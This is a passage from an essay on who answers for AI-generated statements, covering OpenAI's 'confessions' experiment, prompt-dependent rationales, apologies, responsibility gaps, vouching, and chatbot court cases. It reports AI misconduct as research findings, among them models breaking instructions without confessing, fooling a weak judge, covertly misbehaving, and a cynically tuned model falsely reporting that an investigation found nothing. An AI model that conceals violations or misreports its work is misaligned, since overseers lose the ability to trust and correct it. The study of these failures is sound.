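Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is instructed to write a report listing the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the original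 answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but its first sentence, marked "(12)", has only 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. Whether that is a low rate of concealment depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in 60 per cent of cases, it concealed about 7 per cent of its violations, but if it did so in 20 per cent, it concealed 22 per cent.

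OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The answers got worse, which a stronger judge confirmed, but the confessions became more accurate. The researchers compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unlike a human informant, the model gets a reward for confessing and also keeps whatever it gained by cheating. In related work on what it calls self-incrimination, OpenAI trains agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave.

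Hospitals with no-blame reporting schemes rely on a similar idea, that people admit more when they face no penalty for it. The confession is therefore more like an incident report than a hearing. It gives a forum information but, by design, has no consequences for the answer it concerns.

Confessions could help with the drug assistant if the assistant recognised that it hadn't opened the guideline. It could list "cite only what the source contains" as an instruction and report that it hadn't looked at the source, which the hospital could confirm from the logs. But OpenAI found that when a confession missed a failure, the model was usually confused or hadn't recognised its mistake. An assistant that was confident in its false citation would probably report that it had followed the instruction. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour without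 preventing it.

### Rationales that change with the prompt

If a model's explanations depend heavily on its training and instructions, they may reveal more about the people who configured it than about why it gave a particular answer. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters.

Researchers started with everyday rules about fairness and cheating that others had collected earlier from sources such as Reddit. They trained one variant of each model on the rules and another on cynical reversals written by GPT-5 mini. They then gave the original models and the variants 100 dilemmas, such as whether an HR system should expose favouritism in hiring. Some runs included an instruction to be honest and fair, some an opposite instruction, and some neither.

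Two researchers sorted a sample of the models' rationales without knowing which variant had written them. With no extra instruction, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40 per cent of cases and moral principles in another 40 per cent. The cynically trained variant cited self-interest in 85 per cent. In one case, the original model revealed that executives had interfered in an investigation, and gave fairness as its reason. The cynical variant reported that the investigation had found no problems, and gave avoiding "reputational damage" as its reason.

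A few lines of instruction could have as much effect as the training. When told to be honest and fair, even the cynical variant appealed to moral principles every time. When given the opposite instruction, the original model appealed to self-interest in 85 per cent of cases. Each result comes from only 20 rationales. The other two models shifted in the same direction, but Qwen mostly kept to moral reasons and Pixtral often wrote incoherent ones. The cynical training texts were also much longer than the others, so part of the training's effect may come from their style.

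The cynical variants' stated rules were especially clear and consistent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a clear defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one, which at least makes it easier for people to notice that something is wrong.

They nevertheless propose treating rationales as testimony for an audit. They regard the system as a "proxy actor", which supplies an account although it isn't a moral agent. Following Bovens, they argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers rather than internal processes that nobody can observe, so it matters little to them whether the model made up the rationale after giving its answer.

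But a forum also asks whether an explanation is true. If a tribunal learned that the pharmacist's lawyer had invented her reasons, it would check her story against the records and what the ward staff remember, rather than judge the reasons on their merits. If changing one line of instructions changes a system's rationale, that rationale is poor evidence of why the system acted, though it is quite good evidence of how someone set the system up. This supports another conclusion by Nguyen and colleagues, that accountability should extend to whoever selected the system's training data and wrote its instructions.

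### Taking a claim back

Giving reasons is only part of answering a challenge. Michael Williams argues that someone must also withdraw a claim if they can't answer a genuine doubt about it. A salesman may have a reply to every objection, but if nothing anyone said could make him withdraw a claim, questioning him won't show whether the claim is true.

Properly withdrawing a claim also means reconsidering other claims that depend on it and telling the people who relied on it. When the pharmacist admits she had no basis for calling the drugs safe, she must reconsider her advice that the patient needs no extra blood tests. She also has to ring the ward, because the nurses are still relying on what she told them.

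Marchal and colleagues suggest testing whether a system that is corrected on one claim also updates related claims. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's likely positions. They claim that agents generally can't correct their own mistakes without outside feedback, but they cite a 2023 paper for this. Elsewhere they describe newer research agents that compare sources and backtrack when they find a conflict. Relying on outside feedback isn't a bad thing in any case, since a challenge to an answer is a form of it.

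The assistant may admit to the pharmacist that the guideline contains no such statement, but it usually can't contact the twelve other pharmacists who received the same citation last week. Marchal and colleagues propose public logs of significant model updates and a process for retracting outputs that are demonstrably false. Somebody has to run that process, and only the vendor or the hospital is likely to know who received the false claim.

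### An apology and a correction

AI assistants often apologise when they withdraw something they have said. Magnus and colleagues argue that these apologies are empty, like a bank's recorded message that it is sorry for the delay. The philosopher Nick Smith describes the opposite extreme, a categorical apology, which has twelve typical features. These include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, feeling appropriate emotions and committing to doing better. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can fall short of it and still be genuine.

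Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't apologise, because an apology is an act and not a report. The speaker needs the right standing to perform it and has to think of the wrong as her own. An apology also repairs a relationship between two parties who recognise each other as moral agents and can change their conduct deliberately. Even if a chatbot happens to do better after saying sorry, they say, this doesn't show that it had a change of heart. Chatbots also say sorry whether or not they have done anything wrong. When one user told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer from a few days earlier had cost him $130, it said that it was "really sorry" and then asked what the topic had been.

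One possible reply is that people can treat a chatbot's words *as if* they were an apology, just as some philosophers think we can treat its statements as if they were assertions. Magnus and colleagues answer that pretending a chatbot asserts things can direct people to facts about the world, much as pretending there is a hunter in the sky helps a friend find a star when told to "look above Orion's belt". But people who pretend that a chatbot is sorry usually learn only about an imaginary chatbot.

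They make an important exception for a system that apologises more for serious mistakes and refuses to apologise when it has made none, because its apologies would carry information even if it felt no remorse. Suppose that half of all complaints about the drug assistant are justified. If it apologises in response to every complaint, an apology leaves the probability that it made a mistake at 50 per cent. If it apologises in response to 90 per cent of justified complaints and 10 per cent of baseless ones, an apology raises that probability to 90 per cent.

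Magnus and colleagues are convincing about moral apologies, but someone who has received a false citation needs a correction more than remorse. From "The guideline does not contain that statement, and I did not open it," the pharmacist would learn what to stop believing and what went wrong, provided the explanation matches the logs. She would learn neither from "I'm so sorry, I'll be more careful next time," which also includes a promise that perhaps only the developer can keep.

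### Claims that someone can prove wrong

Marchal and colleagues make falsifiability one of three requirements for a trustworthy AI agent, along with competence and virtues such as honesty. They want the agent to present its claims in a form that allows others to prove them wrong, much as a scientific paper has a methods section. When someone asks, it should be able to say:

- how it reached its conclusion, with which tools, and how it vetted its sources;
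- how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence;
- under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold.

The proposal doesn't require the agent to have beliefs or intentions, so it is much easier to meet than a demand for motivating reasons. The pharmacist could check some of the disclosures today. She can see in the logs which tools the assistant used, and she can test the conditions by changing the question and asking again.

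A model can easily write that it relied mainly on the largest trial, but a reader can't confirm from the log or the trial how much weight the model gave each piece of evidence. Marchal and colleagues want a faithful account of the reasoning, not just a plausible one, and they recognise that current chains of thought are often unfaithful. They hope researchers will learn to trace which internal states decided an answer by altering those states, much as researchers who look for beliefs do, though they add that such methods may not work on the largest models.

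Their proposal also depends on someone doing the checking. The assistant's original claim was falsifiable, since anyone could have opened the guideline, but the pharmacist didn't. A longer explanation might have made her less likely to check. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more merely because it had offered one. Their requirement would probably help a hospital auditor who has time to check more than a pharmacist with patients waiting. It could help the pharmacist too if the assistant put the one sentence it relied on next to its answer.

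### Agents that give and demand accounts

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software itself to take part in accountability. They have in mind a process much like the one Bovens defined, and they ask what a software agent would need to give an account or demand one. They illustrate the idea with a fictional earthquake but have not built such an agent.

In their story, an unmapped obstacle delays a robot carrying medical supplies, and the injured get worse. The operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only when the mission is urgent and its map is at least a day old. The mission was urgent, but the map was two hours old. The operator accepts this and lowers the limit to one hour. She also postpones the drones' maintenance so they can survey more often. A few days later several drones stop working,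 and her supervisor finds that she had not consulted a technician.

The robot's answer identifies the rule that needs changing, which a log of its movements would not do. The questions eventually lead to a person who made a bad decision, without anyone having to blame the robot.

This works because the robot looked up the rule and acted on it. The rule caused its behaviour, justified it by the mission's standards, and is what the robot reports when asked. A language model with the same rule in its prompt might cite the rule even if it had not affected the model's behaviour. Cranefield and Oren discuss open problems such as which records an agent should keep and how much of them to include in an account. Language models raise the further problem of how to tell whether the account is true.

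A hospital could get part of the benefit by putting an ordinary program between the assistant and the ward. Before passing on the word "safe", the program would require a passage from the guideline and check that the guideline contained it. This check would have blocked the false citation, and if a nurse asked why, the program could accurately state the rule it had applied. But every such check takes time, and Cranefield and Oren warn that software, like universities, could gain another layer of bureaucracy after each failure.

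The program still couldn't explain why the assistant applied a passage about healthy adults to a patient with kidney failure. If the nurse wanted to know whether the passage did apply to that patient, the pharmacist would have to read it and decide for herself.

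## Which people answer for what an AI system says

The pharmacist has to decide whether the passage applies to her patient, but that alone doesn't make her responsible for everything the assistant printed. She didn't build the assistant, and she may not have chosen to use it. The vendor's engineers have never heard of her patient, and the manager who signed the contract knows little about drugs. Each of them could say, perhaps correctly, that someone else is responsible.

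### The learning lift

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its usual name. He begins with how responsibility is ordinarily divided between a machine's manufacturer and its operator. While the machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what happens, because the manual has given her control over it. If it works differently, the manufacturer answers. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

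Machines that keep learning after they are sold don't fit this scheme. Matthias's best-known example is a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, since the system had changed its own program to suit the building's traffic. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the mistake isn't a sign of a defect. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept cases in which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

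A harm for which nobody is responsible leaves a responsibility gap only if the situation also seems to call for someone to answer for it. If a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of twenty minutes, and it falls into a hole, Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. Daniel Tigard and other critics doubt that the usual examples of responsibility gaps call for anyone to answer. Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that they see such cases as accidents for which we shouldn't look for anyone to hold responsible. In other cases, someone may be responsible. When a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, many philosophers saw a responsibility gap, but the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

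The critics seem right about the lift. Matthias himself allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The manufacturer can't foresee this delay, but it can foresee that experimenting lifts will sometimes strand people. In 2023 The Irish Times reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. He seems to be describing a failure to hold responsible people to account more than a shortage of them.

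### Speaking for the company

People who hear a false statement expect somebody to take it back, so it is harder to dismiss as an accident than a mechanical fault such as a slow lift. Several philosophers think that whoever is behind a machine should answer for what it says. In 2013 Philip Nickel called it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and wrote that responsibility lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that systems that generate language perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. On this proxy view, a chatbot is a little like a press officer, whose words commit the organisation she works for.

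Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple products. Someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa makes a contract with Amazon, and Amazon owes the apology if socks arrive instead. But he thinks the view fails for more sophisticated chatbots. He imagines an Alexa 2.0 that takes about a year to adapt to its owner and comes with a manual that warns of mistakes in the meantime. The device tells the owner that the sun is shining when it isn't. It agrees to turn the oven on at six, but the owner comes home to cold food. A technician from Amazon finds nothing wrong, because the device is still learning. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product, or for a chatbot that made racist remarks, but this product works as advertised. So the company can answer for Alexa in general without being responsible for what it said about the sun.

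Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap in the lift case because a speaker's obligations are to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to the whole town, to be right. Löhr also thinks that nobody can dismiss the case as an accident, since it is hard to understand what an assertion is without supposing that someone is committed to it.

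This leaves him with a dilemma. We could widen the concept of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, or deny that chatbots speak, which he says would leave us with no language for what they do. He prefers to widen the concept.

We would lose less by taking the other option than he suggests. Like a road sign, the assistant's sentence can be meaningful and false without a speaker, so the pharmacist loses only the right to hold the assistant to its word. Widening the concept of responsibility wouldn't help her much, because a chatbot that we called responsible still couldn't ring the ward. Nickel's words "or with nobody at all" also allow a defender of the proxy view to say that some of a chatbot's sentences are nobody's speech.

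### An assistant that has stopped learning

Löhr's examples depend on a product that keeps learning in its owner's home. The hospital's assistant doesn't keep learning. It starts each conversation in the same state, and every customer has the same model. Suppose that the vendor also developed the system. It therefore can't tell the hospital to wait for the assistant to learn from use.

The vendor can also test the model before selling it, by asking it thousands of drug questions and counting the false citations. If one answer in 1,000 contains one, and the hospital's staff ask 200 questions a day, the vendor should expect about one false citation every five days at this hospital. It can't predict which answers will be wrong, but it can still warn customers, block citations that the software never looked up, or keep the product off the market. If the assistant kept notes on each pharmacist's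 habits, Löhr's objection would regain some force, but only for mistakes that came from the notes.

So the vendor has to answer for the product. But Löhr is still right that this is different from having made each statement. If the nurse asked the company why it thought the two drugs were safe together, it would have to admit that nobody there had ever considered the question. It could explain only how its software came to cite a source without opening it. The publisher of a printed drug handbook could give a better answer, because somebody wrote each entry and can say what evidence supports it.

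It is also unclear whom the assistant would be speaking for. If it speaks for the engineers, as Green and Michel hold, people with no medical training have advised on a patient they know nothing about. If it speaks for the hospital, the pharmacist has received a false assurance from her own employer. The proxy view works best when somebody chose the content. If the hospital loads its own list of forbidden combinations into the assistant and the assistant repeats an entry, the hospital has told its staff that the combination is forbidden. The false citation is different because the claim about the guideline originated with the assistant, and no person made it until the pharmacist passed it on.

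### Vouching

Sparrow and Flenady deny that machines can testify and want a person to vouch for a machine's output instead. That person accepts responsibility for the output's quality and may have to defend it.

A person who vouches for a machine's output has to be rational, suitably qualified and in the right position, and the community that relies on her decides whether she is. Membership of a professional body or a history of good judgement may help to show it. She usually needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, but she doesn't need a complete explanation of how it works. The community can also change its mind. Sparrow and Flenady compare its standards to judge-made law, in which later judges can revoke or revise earlier decisions. For this reason, they think people can only plaster over the testimony gap and never close it.

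Suppose a nurse asks the pharmacist why the drugs are safe, and the pharmacist replies, "The machine said so." Sparrow and Flenady use a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell to explain what is wrong with this answer. An exculpation is a reason not to blame someone for holding a belief, while a justification is a reason to think the belief is true. If the hospital had ordered its staff to rely on the machine, the pharmacist's reply might excuse her from blame, but it wouldn't give the nurse a reason to think the drugs are safe. To justify her claim, the pharmacist would have to add a reason to rely on the machine, such as that it had answered 490 of 500 similar test questions correctly, or that the log showed it had opened the guideline.

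Matthias anticipated part of this remedy and thought it wouldn't always work. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images for hospitals that have no experienced pathologist. It would be pointless to require an expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, since these hospitals need the system because they have no expert.

That is a good objection to checking every result, but someone can vouch for a system from a distance. The designers of the cancer system made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made it raise more false alarms. Suppose it tests 1,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer. It detects 49 of them and wrongly reports cancer in 95 of the other 950. Then 855 of its 856 all-clears are right, but only 49 of its 144 positive results are, or about a third. A pathologist in a distant city who had studied these figures could vouch for the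 all-clears, but could vouch for a positive result only as a reason to do another test. Sparrow and Flenady likewise say that even when someone may properly vouch for a machine, there is still the question of which conclusions its output supports.

How people use a machine's output also matters. Sparrow and Flenady discuss software that predicts crime. Experts may be able to testify that it works reliably. But if the police use it to justify arresting members of a minority they have long over-policed, people other than the experts are entitled to a say in whether the output is a good enough reason for the arrests.

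In the drug case, the vendor might vouch for the assistant's answers to common questions about adults, and so might the hospital's chief pharmacist after running her own tests. Neither has vouched for the answer about this patient. The pharmacist who told the ward that the combination was fine vouched for it, although she may not have thought of it that way. Sparrow and Flenady worry about cases where others assign this role to someone who hasn't accepted it or can't fulfil it. If the hospital's policy is that pharmacists "remain responsible for all outputs", but they have no access to the guideline and must process forty orders an hour, the hospital has made them the people to blame without giving them any grounds to vouch for the answers.

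### Opaque instruments in science

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that anyone can take this kind of responsibility for many of the AI systems that scientists now use. She starts from a view popular among philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together, which is that members of a large research team have to trust one another because they often lack the time or expertise to check one another's work. On this view, trust is more than reliance, because people can betray our trust, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. We can therefore trust only those who can take responsibility for what they do.

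Scientists can't trust an instrument in this sense, and they may not understand how it works. On the usual view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, they can still rely on it if somebody who deserves their trust understands it and takes responsibility for it. But many AI applications compute so fast, and in such complex ways, that no human can fully grasp how they reach their results. Developers understand them little better than the scientists who use them. One could treat a scientist and her AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for the whole, but she would still be taking responsibility for something opaque to her. Koskinen thinks no available account fits both how scientists use AI and the role of trust in science.

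Uwe Peters has replied that human work involves uncertainty too. Koskinen already accepts much of what he relies on. She says that researchers' own thinking isn't fully transparent to them, and that none of them can be aware of every background assumption. Scientists deal with these limits through training, required documentation, and review by others. If a chemist can answer for a result without knowing exactly what happened in her brain, it seems too much to demand that somebody follow every step inside a neural network.

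Peters's reply succeeds against the demand for *full* responsibility. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, but they could defend a prescription by pointing to other patients' results. A hospital can defend its use of an AI system in the same way if it has good test results.

But test results are less informative about new kinds of case. Žliobaitė (2025) describes AI methods in science as measuring instruments that learn from data how to turn observations into quantities, whereas older instruments used fixed functions based on physics. Someone who knows the physics of a mercury thermometer can explain why it will work in a room where nobody has tried it. Someone who knows only how a learned instrument performed on last year's samples can say much less about how it will perform on a new type of sample. She can take responsibility for using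 it on the kinds of sample it has been tested on, provided she also states the limits of that testing. Colleagues can question a chemist about her experiment and discover that she lied, but with an AI system they have to question whoever tested it.

### Answering without being at fault

Some of the people involved may have to answer even if they did everything right. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. He understands responsibility as answerability, and proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

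- she caused the harm or contributed to it;
- she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener calls this strict answerability because it doesn't require fault. His main example is Bernard Williams's careful lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that this was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. They can demand to know what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply, even if it is short. Kiener explains this with an idea of John Gardner's. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and fails to, the reason doesn't disappear. He should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver's precautions failed to protect the child, so the next best thing he can do includes answering to the parents.

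Angela Smith holds that people answer for what reflects their judgement. The driver's accident doesn't reflect his judgement, so Kiener's sense of answerability is wider than Smith's.

Suppose the patient who took the two drugs has a serious bleed. The developer built a system that can cite a guideline without opening it, the hospital bought the system and gave it to staff, and the pharmacist passed on its answer. All three contributed to the bleed and had an obligation to protect patients from dangerous drug combinations. Kiener would say that each is answerable, however small their contribution, although a smaller contribution may make the obligation to reply less pressing. A night pharmacist who would have given the same bad advice if the ward had called later isn't answerable for the bleed, because she did nothing to cause it.

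Kiener recognises that having too many responsible people is also a problem. A patient can't question every engineer, tester and manager who worked on the system, but picking one would be arbitrary. He suggests that somebody can solve this by volunteering, which permits others to hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. In a hospital, this could be a chief pharmacist who agrees to explain the assistant's errors to patients. Unlike someone who vouches for the assistant, she can volunteer after the event and doesn't need to have thought it was reliable.

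His account covers only harm, so if the patient in the drug case stays well, it doesn't make anyone answerable for the false statement. We could extend it by saying that the developer, the hospital and the pharmacist also had to guard against misinforming the ward, and that all three helped misinform it. But the lorry example is persuasive largely because a child has died, and it isn't obvious that a careful person owes much to someone she briefly and harmlessly misinformed.

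The other limit is that Kiener shows somebody owes an explanation, whereas Matthias was worried about whom we could justly blame or make liable. Kiener replies that once people answer to one another properly, it's unclear why we would still need blame, and that blame can follow if their answers reveal a fault. This reply is more convincing for bad advice than for a death. Even so, the nurse could get an honest explanation from all three of how the mistake reached her ward and still not know which drugs to give.

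### Complicity in someone else's carelessness

The developer and the hospital may also share the blame for the pharmacist's failure to check. Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, argues that people can be complicit in another person's bad reasoning, much as they can be complicit in a crime. He proposes three conditions, all of which have to hold:

- the person contributes causally to someone else's epistemic harm or wrongdoing, and does so voluntarily or at least not by accident;
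- she knows that she is contributing, or is to blame for not knowing;
- she knows that what she contributes to is epistemically wrong or harmful, or is to blame for not knowing.

Someone can be complicit without sharing the other person's aims. Boult's example is Carl, a newscaster who writes cleverly misleading monologues because a divided country brings him higher ratings. He believes little of what he says, and his own reasoning may be careful. But he knows he is encouraging his viewers to reason badly, so Boult thinks Carl shares the epistemic blame for their failings and is also morally to blame for his own conduct. A sceptic could reply that Carl deserves only moral blame, for damaging other people's thinking. On either view, he has to answer for what he did to his audience.

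A vendor would resemble Carl if it knew that its assistant invented citations and that busy pharmacists rarely open them, but still advertised every answer as "backed by guidelines" because this helped sales. If it had tested the citations properly and warned customers about the remaining errors, it would probably not be complicit. The hospital's position depends on what it knew and what it told its staff.

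| | A question to ask them | Strictly answerable if the patient bleeds? | Complicit in the failure to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why can the system cite a source that it hasn't opened? | Yes | Perhaps, if it knew that users wouldn't check and encouraged them to rely on the citations |
| Hospital | What did you test, and what did you tell your staff? | Yes | Perhaps, if it discouraged checking or ignored reports of false citations |
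| Pharmacist | What did you check before you told the ward? | Yes | No, because the failure is her own |

Boult borrows a way of grading complicity from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. People are more to blame the more essential and central their contribution was, the more they shared the wrongdoer's aims, and the worse the wrongdoing was. The executive who approved the advertisement would be more to blame than one of several hundred contractors who rewarded confident answers when rating the model's output. The contractor could say that her ratings made no difference. Boult would ask what she could reasonably have expected her ratings to do, rather than whether the model would have turned out the same without her.

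Complicity also requires a culpable failing by someone else. If the hospital gave the pharmacist no chance to check, she may have a full excuse, leaving no culpable failing of hers for the hospital to share. The hospital would then have to answer directly for how it organised her work. Similarly, if the assistant can't be at fault for its false citation, nobody can share its fault, though the developer can still be complicit in the pharmacist's carelessness or be careless itself.

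### Deferring to a system that is right more often

The pharmacist should have opened the guideline because the assistant's citation was a weak reason to believe its claim. Her duties are less clear if the assistant has a better record than she does. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls a system an artificial epistemic authority if it is reliably better placed than its users to judge some kind of question and they recognise this.

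On one view, which Linda Zagzebski and others defend for human authorities, the authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons. Suppose the assistant is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no drug questions, the pharmacist is right about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 230 of 1,000 cases, and the assistant will be right in 190 of those. The pharmacist will be right 950 times if she always follows the assistant, but only 800 times if she always follows her own judgement. Any compromise seems likely to make her less accurate than always following the assistant.

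Lange has three objections to letting an AI system replace the user's reasons altogether. The system may not have considered something the user knows, and its good record may lead her to assume that it has. It may gradually shape what she reads and believes until she can no longer notice its mistakes. And if it gives no reasons, she abandons her own and gets none in return. He proposes that she treat its output as one strong reason among others. She should defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

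- the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a human expert or another system of similar reliability disagrees;
- she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The last of these can matter a good deal. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 cases the pharmacist knows something about the patient that the assistant wasn't told, and that in those cases she would be right 15 times and the assistant 5 times. If she overrules it only in those cases, her total rises from 950 to 960. This supports Lange against anyone who thinks the pharmacist should ignore her own evidence completely. It doesn't support overruling the assistant whenever she has doubts, because the assistant is still right in most disagreements.

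Lange's rule is closer to the view he rejects than he suggests. When none of the four situations applies, the user defers to the system, and her own reasons don't affect what she believes. But she has to keep thinking to notice when one does apply, so Lange expects his rule to help experts keep their skills. He thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

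A user who defers to an assistant therefore still answers for how she does it. The pharmacist should know which kinds of questions the assistant has answered well, and tell it about the patient's kidney failure before she asks. If a colleague disagrees with the assistant, she should find out why. A colleague's answer isn't a second opinion if the colleague merely asked the same assistant.

She may not have to open the source every time. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, finding each mistake will take her about 33 hours. That might be worth it if the mistake would kill someone, but not if it would cause a mild headache. If only one question in ten is about a potentially fatal combination, she can check only those, which takes a tenth of the time and still catches the most dangerous mistakes.

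She also owes the ward an accurate account of what her advice is based on. If she has only deferred to the assistant and tells the nurse "The drugs are safe together," she may not be able to defend that when the nurse asks why. She could instead say, "The assistant says they are safe, it is nearly always right about this sort of patient, and I haven't opened the guideline." She can defend that statement, and it lets the nurse decide whether to wait while somebody checks the guideline.

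## How courts and publishers assign responsibility for AI statements

Ward staff can ask the pharmacist to explain. People who get a false answer from a company's chatbot, or find a false accusation against them in a search engine's summary, often can't get the company to resolve the problem, and some have sued. Judges then have to decide who must pay or stop publishing the statement, regardless of what philosophers conclude about belief and assertion.

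### A refund that Air Canada didn't offer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within days. The airline eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but didn't pay the refund.

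*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's online small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is famous for the argument that the airline's chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal member's summary of what the defence amounted to, though Schneier and Sanders (2026) quote them as the airline's own in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but hadn't explained why.

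The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of the company's website, it held, and the company is responsible for everything on the site. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- relying on it cost Moffatt money.

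Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada told Ars Technica that it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

The tribunal found negligence on very little evidence. Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody examined how the false advice came about or what testing might have caught it. The tribunal inferred a lack of care mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot and the airline's web page. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without fault, and that describes this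 case fairly well.

### Two doctors and a title they didn't have

In April 2025, the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When the question was rephrased, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". The directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors, but neither had trained as a specialist, and the last two titles don't exist in Germany.

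A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued under the law on unfair competition and later published the judgment online. The company argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. It also argued that the developer had trained the chatbot only on accurate texts from the company, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the data or a missing safeguard had caused the error.

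On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct, not a third party's wrongdoing that the company had merely failed to prevent. The court reasoned that the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough control over it. As evidence of control, the court cited the fact that the false answers stopped after the company responded to the complaint by having an instruction added to the prompt and a filter installed for the German word for "specialist".

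The filter shows only that the company could prevent this error once it knew of it, not that it could have prevented errors in general. But the court also argued that, even if the company were liable only for carelessness, it should have expected people choosing a cosmetic doctor to ask about specialist titles and tested for that question before the launch. As with Matthias's learning lift, the company could foresee the kind of error without foreseeing the particular one.

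The court also denied that consumers routinely check what chatbots tell them. It thought many consumers trust computers more than people, and observed that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted the answers. It did not decide whether the result would be different if a user had provoked the error with a leading question. The pharmacist's "These two are fine together, aren't they?" might count as one.

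The court ordered the doctors' company, Aesthetify GmbH, to stop using the titles or face fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The company was the defendant, although DLA Piper's headline describes the doctors as liable. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper describes the case as already on appeal, while CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records only that the ruling wasn't final in June and could still be appealed.

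### Whether an AI summary is Google's own statement

A company whose chatbot describes its services is plainly talking about itself. Search engines are a harder case because they mostly show what others have written. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which the search box had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes from web pages, appeared above the ordinary results. It began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that discussed other companies and didn't mention the publisher.

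Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. It also said that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

LG München I (2026), a regional court, ordered Google to stop displaying most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a subsidiary. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the software had reworded and rearranged the material, added its own advice to readers and, more importantly, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court compared users who don't check the links with people who read only the front page of a newspaper, where a complete statement can be unlawful even if a correction is available inside. It added that the overview would be much less useful than Google claimed if everyone had to open every link.

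The judges also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have no remedy for a falsehood that took some work to expose. The publishers couldn't sue the websites, since those had never made the accusation. The court treated this as a reason to hold Google liable. It is a better argument about who should have to remove a false statement than about who is to blame, because the need for a remedy doesn't show that anyone was at fault. Under the German rule the court applied, whoever causes such an interference must stop it, with or without fault, so the court could decide the case without finding that anybody at Google had reasoned badly.

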